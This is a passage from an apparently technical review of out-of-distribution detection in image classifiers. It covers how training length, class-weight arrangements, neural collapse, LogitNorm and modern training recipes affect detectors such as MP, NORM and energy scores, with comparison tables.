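Begon and Geurts attribute the poor early results to misclassified test images, since these indicators depend on the predicted class. At the first pause, the half-trained CIFAR-10 network is about as accurate as their finished CIFAR-100 network (77.5%), which makes comparing the two fairer. T1000's AUROC is similar for these two networks on house numbers (82.7% and 84.6%) and on Tiny ImageNet (77.5% and 78.0%), which supports their view that accuracy explains much of the gap between the finished networks. On noise, however, the half-trained network is at chance, while the CIFAR-100 network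 reaches 89.9%.

They attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training mainly raises its confidence. Training can easily do this by pushing all inputs, including unfamiliar ones, away from the decision boundaries.

But a general increase in scale isn't enough to explain the decline. If every feature vector became twice as long, NORM, ANG and PROJ would rank the inputs as before, and so would the largest logit if the biases are negligible. The AUROC can fall only if the feature vectors of OOD inputs change more than those of ID inputs, or in a different way. The declines on house numbers suggest that the change is mostly in length. NORM measures only length and declines most, T1000 combines length with direction and declines less, and ANG ignores length and loses about one point.

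The decline also varies between training runs. Between the 97.5% pause and the end of training, the standard deviation on house numbers rises from 0.4 to 3.1 points for T1000 and from 0.7 to 10.9 for NORM. The learning rate may contribute. The training schedule cut it tenfold after epochs 150 and 300, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of smaller steps.

The indicators retain some information. Begon and Geurts fit a supervised classifier to all of them using OOD examples, and it stays at about 99.7% on house numbers and 91% on Tiny ImageNet from the 95% pause onwards. A developer could therefore stop early, giving up about half a point of accuracy for better detection, but would need OOD examples to find the right moment to stop.

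### Equal accuracy with different boundaries

Training can also lower the loss by arranging the classes better, without making any feature vector longer. The frozen-weights experiment of Pearce and colleagues isolates this effect, since their digit classifiers were equally accurate but detected pictures of clothing well only with equally spaced or freely trained class weights. In one of the arrangements with poor detection, the "sandwich", one class lies between two others whose weights point in opposite directions. Another stacks the boundaries behind one another. (The stacked weights had to change during training because optimisation otherwise failed.)

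The cross-entropy was higher for the arrangements with poor detection, so the loss reveals a difference that accuracy conceals.

Stacking can do this with a single feature u. Suppose three classes are centred at u = −4, 0 and 4, with logits −3u − 6, 0 and 3u − 6. The boundaries lie at −2 and 2, and the classifier gives every class centre a probability of at least 99.5%. An unfamiliar image that contains none of the learned patterns has u = 0, the centre of the middle class, so its MP is only 0.005. With equally spaced weights and no biases, a zero feature vector would give each class a probability of one third.

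The two experiments are compatible if training improves the arrangement early and mostly increases confidence later. In the digit experiment, the freely trained weights gave good detection after only two epochs, although that task is much easier than CIFAR-10.

### The dispute over neural collapse

In neural collapse, the classes are equally spaced and the features of each class shrink to a point. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) argue in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that this shrinking helps detection. They compared the layers of a VGG17, an older type of image network, trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four sets of OOD images. The more strongly a layer's class features had collapsed, the better it detected OOD images (a correlation of 0.77), but the worse it served as a starting point for learning to classify those images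 (a correlation of −0.60).

Harun and colleagues therefore give each task its own layer. Their network has an encoder, whose features serve for learning new classes, followed by a projector, whose features feed the classifier. Tight clusters in the encoder would make new classes hard to tell apart, so they add this term to the training loss:

−(1/N) Σ_n ln (distance from feature vector n to its nearest neighbour in the batch)

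N is the number of examples in the batch, and the method scales the vectors to length 1 before measuring the distances. The term becomes very large when two vectors almost coincide, so it keeps the encoder's features spread out. In the projector, the method instead encourages collapse by fixing the weights in an equally spaced arrangement. It detects OOD inputs with the energy score, computed from the logits of the whole network.

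The correlation across layers is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because depth could be responsible for both the collapse and the better detection. Later layers are usually more collapsed, but they also respond to larger and more complete patterns. Pearce and colleagues found that adding layers improved detection even when it no longer improved accuracy. Comparing layers therefore doesn't show how further collapse in the last layer would affect detection.

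Studies that force the features to be compact give mixed results. In Zhang and Xiang's CIFAR-100 experiments, the centre loss, which penalises features far from their class mean, made the largest logit and the cosine slightly worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It made feature length better at it, and the improvement was largest when the last layer was a cosine classifier, which normalises the features.

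*One Model, Many Behaviors* includes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of same-class images together. Its AUROC averaged 79.0% over 21 detectors and eight sets of OOD images, compared with 88.9% for an ordinarily trained network of similar accuracy. But Park and colleagues found that NAN worked well on a contrastively trained ResNet-50. The two studies used different detectors and OOD images, so these results don't show whether the training itself helps.

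The layer may matter as well. Harun and colleagues collapse a layer on top of an encoder whose features they keep varied, so information about unfamiliar images can survive until the last steps. But in Yang and colleagues' single-domain networks, the features lost dimensions as training continued, and detection got worse. Tight classes can help separate ID from OOD inputs only if the network still computes different features for the two. This explanation would reconcile much of the evidence, but testing it would require changing the layer, the normalisation and the score one at a time, which none of these experiments does.

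*One Model, Many Behaviors* finds that some training recipes with poor detection produce features with a smaller total variance. Total variance includes both the spread within classes and the distances between them, whereas neural collapse makes the spread small relative to those distances. Halving every feature vector, for example, would cut the total variance to a quarter without changing that ratio. Low total variance in a network that detects poorly is therefore not evidence that neural collapse caused the problem.

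### Training with normalised logits

If the growth in confidence is what harms detection late in training, one remedy is to make longer logits useless for lowering the loss. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, propose a loss called LogitNorm that does this. They had observed that the logit vector z = (z_1, …, z_K) of a Wide ResNet grew longer throughout training on CIFAR-10, both for CIFAR-10 images and for house numbers. LogitNorm divides the logits by their length ‖z‖ before computing the cross-entropy:

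loss = −ln ( e^(z_y/(τ‖z‖)) / Σ_j e^(z_j/(τ‖z‖)) )

Multiplying all the logits by the same factor no longer changes the loss, so training can lower it only by changing the direction of the logit vector. The constant τ limits how confident the network can become in training. If ten logits form a vector of length 1, the largest can exceed all the others by at most √(10/9) ≈ 1.05. With τ = 1, the top probability then can't exceed 24%, and the loss can't fall below 1.42. With τ = 0.04, the value used for CIFAR-10, the gap can reach 26, which allows a top probability of almost exactly 1.

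At test time, Wei and colleagues use the ordinary softmax, without dividing the logits by their length or by τ. The length therefore contributes to the score, even though training never encouraged longer logits for familiar images. Zhang and Xiang found the same with feature length in their cosine classifiers. In Wei and colleagues' example, an ordinary network gives both a CIFAR-10 image and an OOD image a top probability of 1.0, to the precision shown, while the LogitNorm network gives the CIFAR-10 image 0.66 and the OOD image 0.14.

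LogitNorm also conflicts with the premise of the optimality-based indicators. Shrinking all the last layer's weights and biases by the same factor leaves the LogitNorm loss unchanged but reduces the weight decay penalty. The sum of the two can therefore always be lowered, so no nonzero weights satisfy the optimality condition for the last layer. In practice, training stops at some balance between weight decay and the size of its steps. MP still works much better in a network trained with LogitNorm than in an ordinary one, so good detection doesn't depend on reaching an optimum of the loss.

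The table compares MP in Wide ResNets trained with the two losses, averaged over five runs:

| ID data | OOD images | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, LogitNorm | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 50.3% | 8.0% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 64.1% | 28.6% | 86.3% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places (scenes) | 60.2% | 31.6% | 87.4% | 93.7% |
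| CIFAR-10 | Average of six sets | 49.5% | 15.7% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.1% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places (scenes) | 81.1% | 80.2% | 75.6% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 79.8% | 58.5% | 75.1% | 85.7% |

The gains are large on CIFAR-10 but uneven on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 falls from 67.9% to 13.9% on cropped LSUN scenes but hardly changes on the Places scenes. Most detectors do worst on classes similar to the training classes, and none of the six sets consists of such classes.

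Wei and colleagues report that LogitNorm maintains classification accuracy and also improves ODIN, the energy score and GradNorm. A penalty that holds the logits near a constant length did not work well. They argue that large logits cause overconfidence, which makes OOD inputs harder to detect. This explanation is incomplete, because scaling every input's logits by the same factor wouldn't change how the largest logit ranks inputs. The improvement must come from changes in the relative lengths or directions of the logits. LogitNorm requires training the classifier with the new loss, so it isn't an option for someone who receives a finished network.

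### Training recipes

Modern training recipes improve accuracy in ways that the original indicators were not designed for. *One Model, Many Behaviors* measures their effect by keeping the architecture and the training images fixed. It covers 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The OOD sets range from similar photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns. The AUROCs below are averages over all 21 detectors and eight OOD sets:

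| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strongest setting | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

(Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. AugMix combines several distorted versions of one image. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels. TorchVision 2 is a newer PyTorch recipe that combines MixUp and CutMix with other techniques.)

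Detection improves with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50, mainly because strong adversarial training harms both detection and accuracy. Above that level, the relationship is weakly negative. The TorchVision 2 network is the most accurate of the 56, but only the network in the top row of the table has a lower average AUROC.

Longer training had little effect on detection. Doubling the training time with PixMix, another way of altering the training images, raised accuracy from 77.4% to 78.2% and lowered the average AUROC from 88.1% to 87.3%. MoCo v3 first learns features without labels and then trains a classifier on them. Extending it from 100 to 1,000 epochs raised accuracy by 5.6 points and the AUROC by only 1.5 points.

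Higher accuracy raises MP's AUROC partly by increasing the share of ID images that are correctly classified. Across the networks in the study, the AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified ID images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. The AUROC over all ID images is the average of these two, weighted by each group's share, so raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would add 1.2 points if both stayed the same. The change in recipe can easily outweigh this gain. On iNaturalist, the FPR95 of the largest logit was 30.6% with the original recipe, 57.7% with MixUp, 70.9% with CutMix and 77.5% with TorchVision 2.

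One possible reason follows from the optimality argument. TorchVision 2 also uses label smoothing, which takes a little of the target probability from the true class and shares it among all classes. If that amount is 0.1 and there are a thousand classes, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. A training input that meets its target exactly then has an MP of about 0.1, and its winning logit is 9.1 above the others. An input with an MP of 0.001 is further from the optimum, yet it counts as more familiar under MP. MixUp and CutMix also replace the single correct label with a mixture. The reasoning behind MP, that a familiar input has nearly all its probability on one class, therefore doesn't hold in the same form for these networks.

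Label smoothing and LogitNorm both discourage extreme confidence in training, but they act on different quantities, which may be why LogitNorm improves detection while label smoothing is part of a recipe with poor detection. Label smoothing gives the gap between logits a target value, which tends to make the largest logits of ID images alike, whereas LogitNorm lets the length of the logit vector differ between inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* finds that the largest logits of ID images vary less under MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 and overlap more with those of OOD images, but it doesn't test label smoothing separately.

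### How far a ranking carries over

In the same study, the type of OOD image accounts for 34% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of detector for only 7%, and the particular combination of network and detector for 21%. Excluding the similar photographs, on which nearly all detectors struggle, raises the combination's share to about a third.

SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy score, has the best average rank, but that is only 5.2 out of 21. MP ranks low on average. GradNorm is best or nearly best on the original network, which the paper describes as a sign of specialisation to ordinary training. GEN declines very little as training recipes raise accuracy above the original level. Compared with the original network, fDBD, which divides boundary distances by the distance from the training mean, loses an average of 2.2 points, and GRAM, which uses statistics from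 several layers, loses 1.7. GRAM and the full version of fDBD are the most stable detectors, but both need training data, so someone who has only the network can't use them.

A smaller test with four ViT-B/16 networks gave similar results. These networks were more accurate than most of the ResNets but no better at detection, and methods based on distances or feature statistics performed better than those that reshape activations.

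These results limit what an operator can infer from published rankings. Begon and Geurts tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with weights about as accurate as those of the original recipe. PyTorch's newer recipe produces a network with the same architecture and classes but very different features and logits. An operator who reads that ODIN or ANG++ ranked first on a ResNet-50 therefore needs to know which weights the test used.
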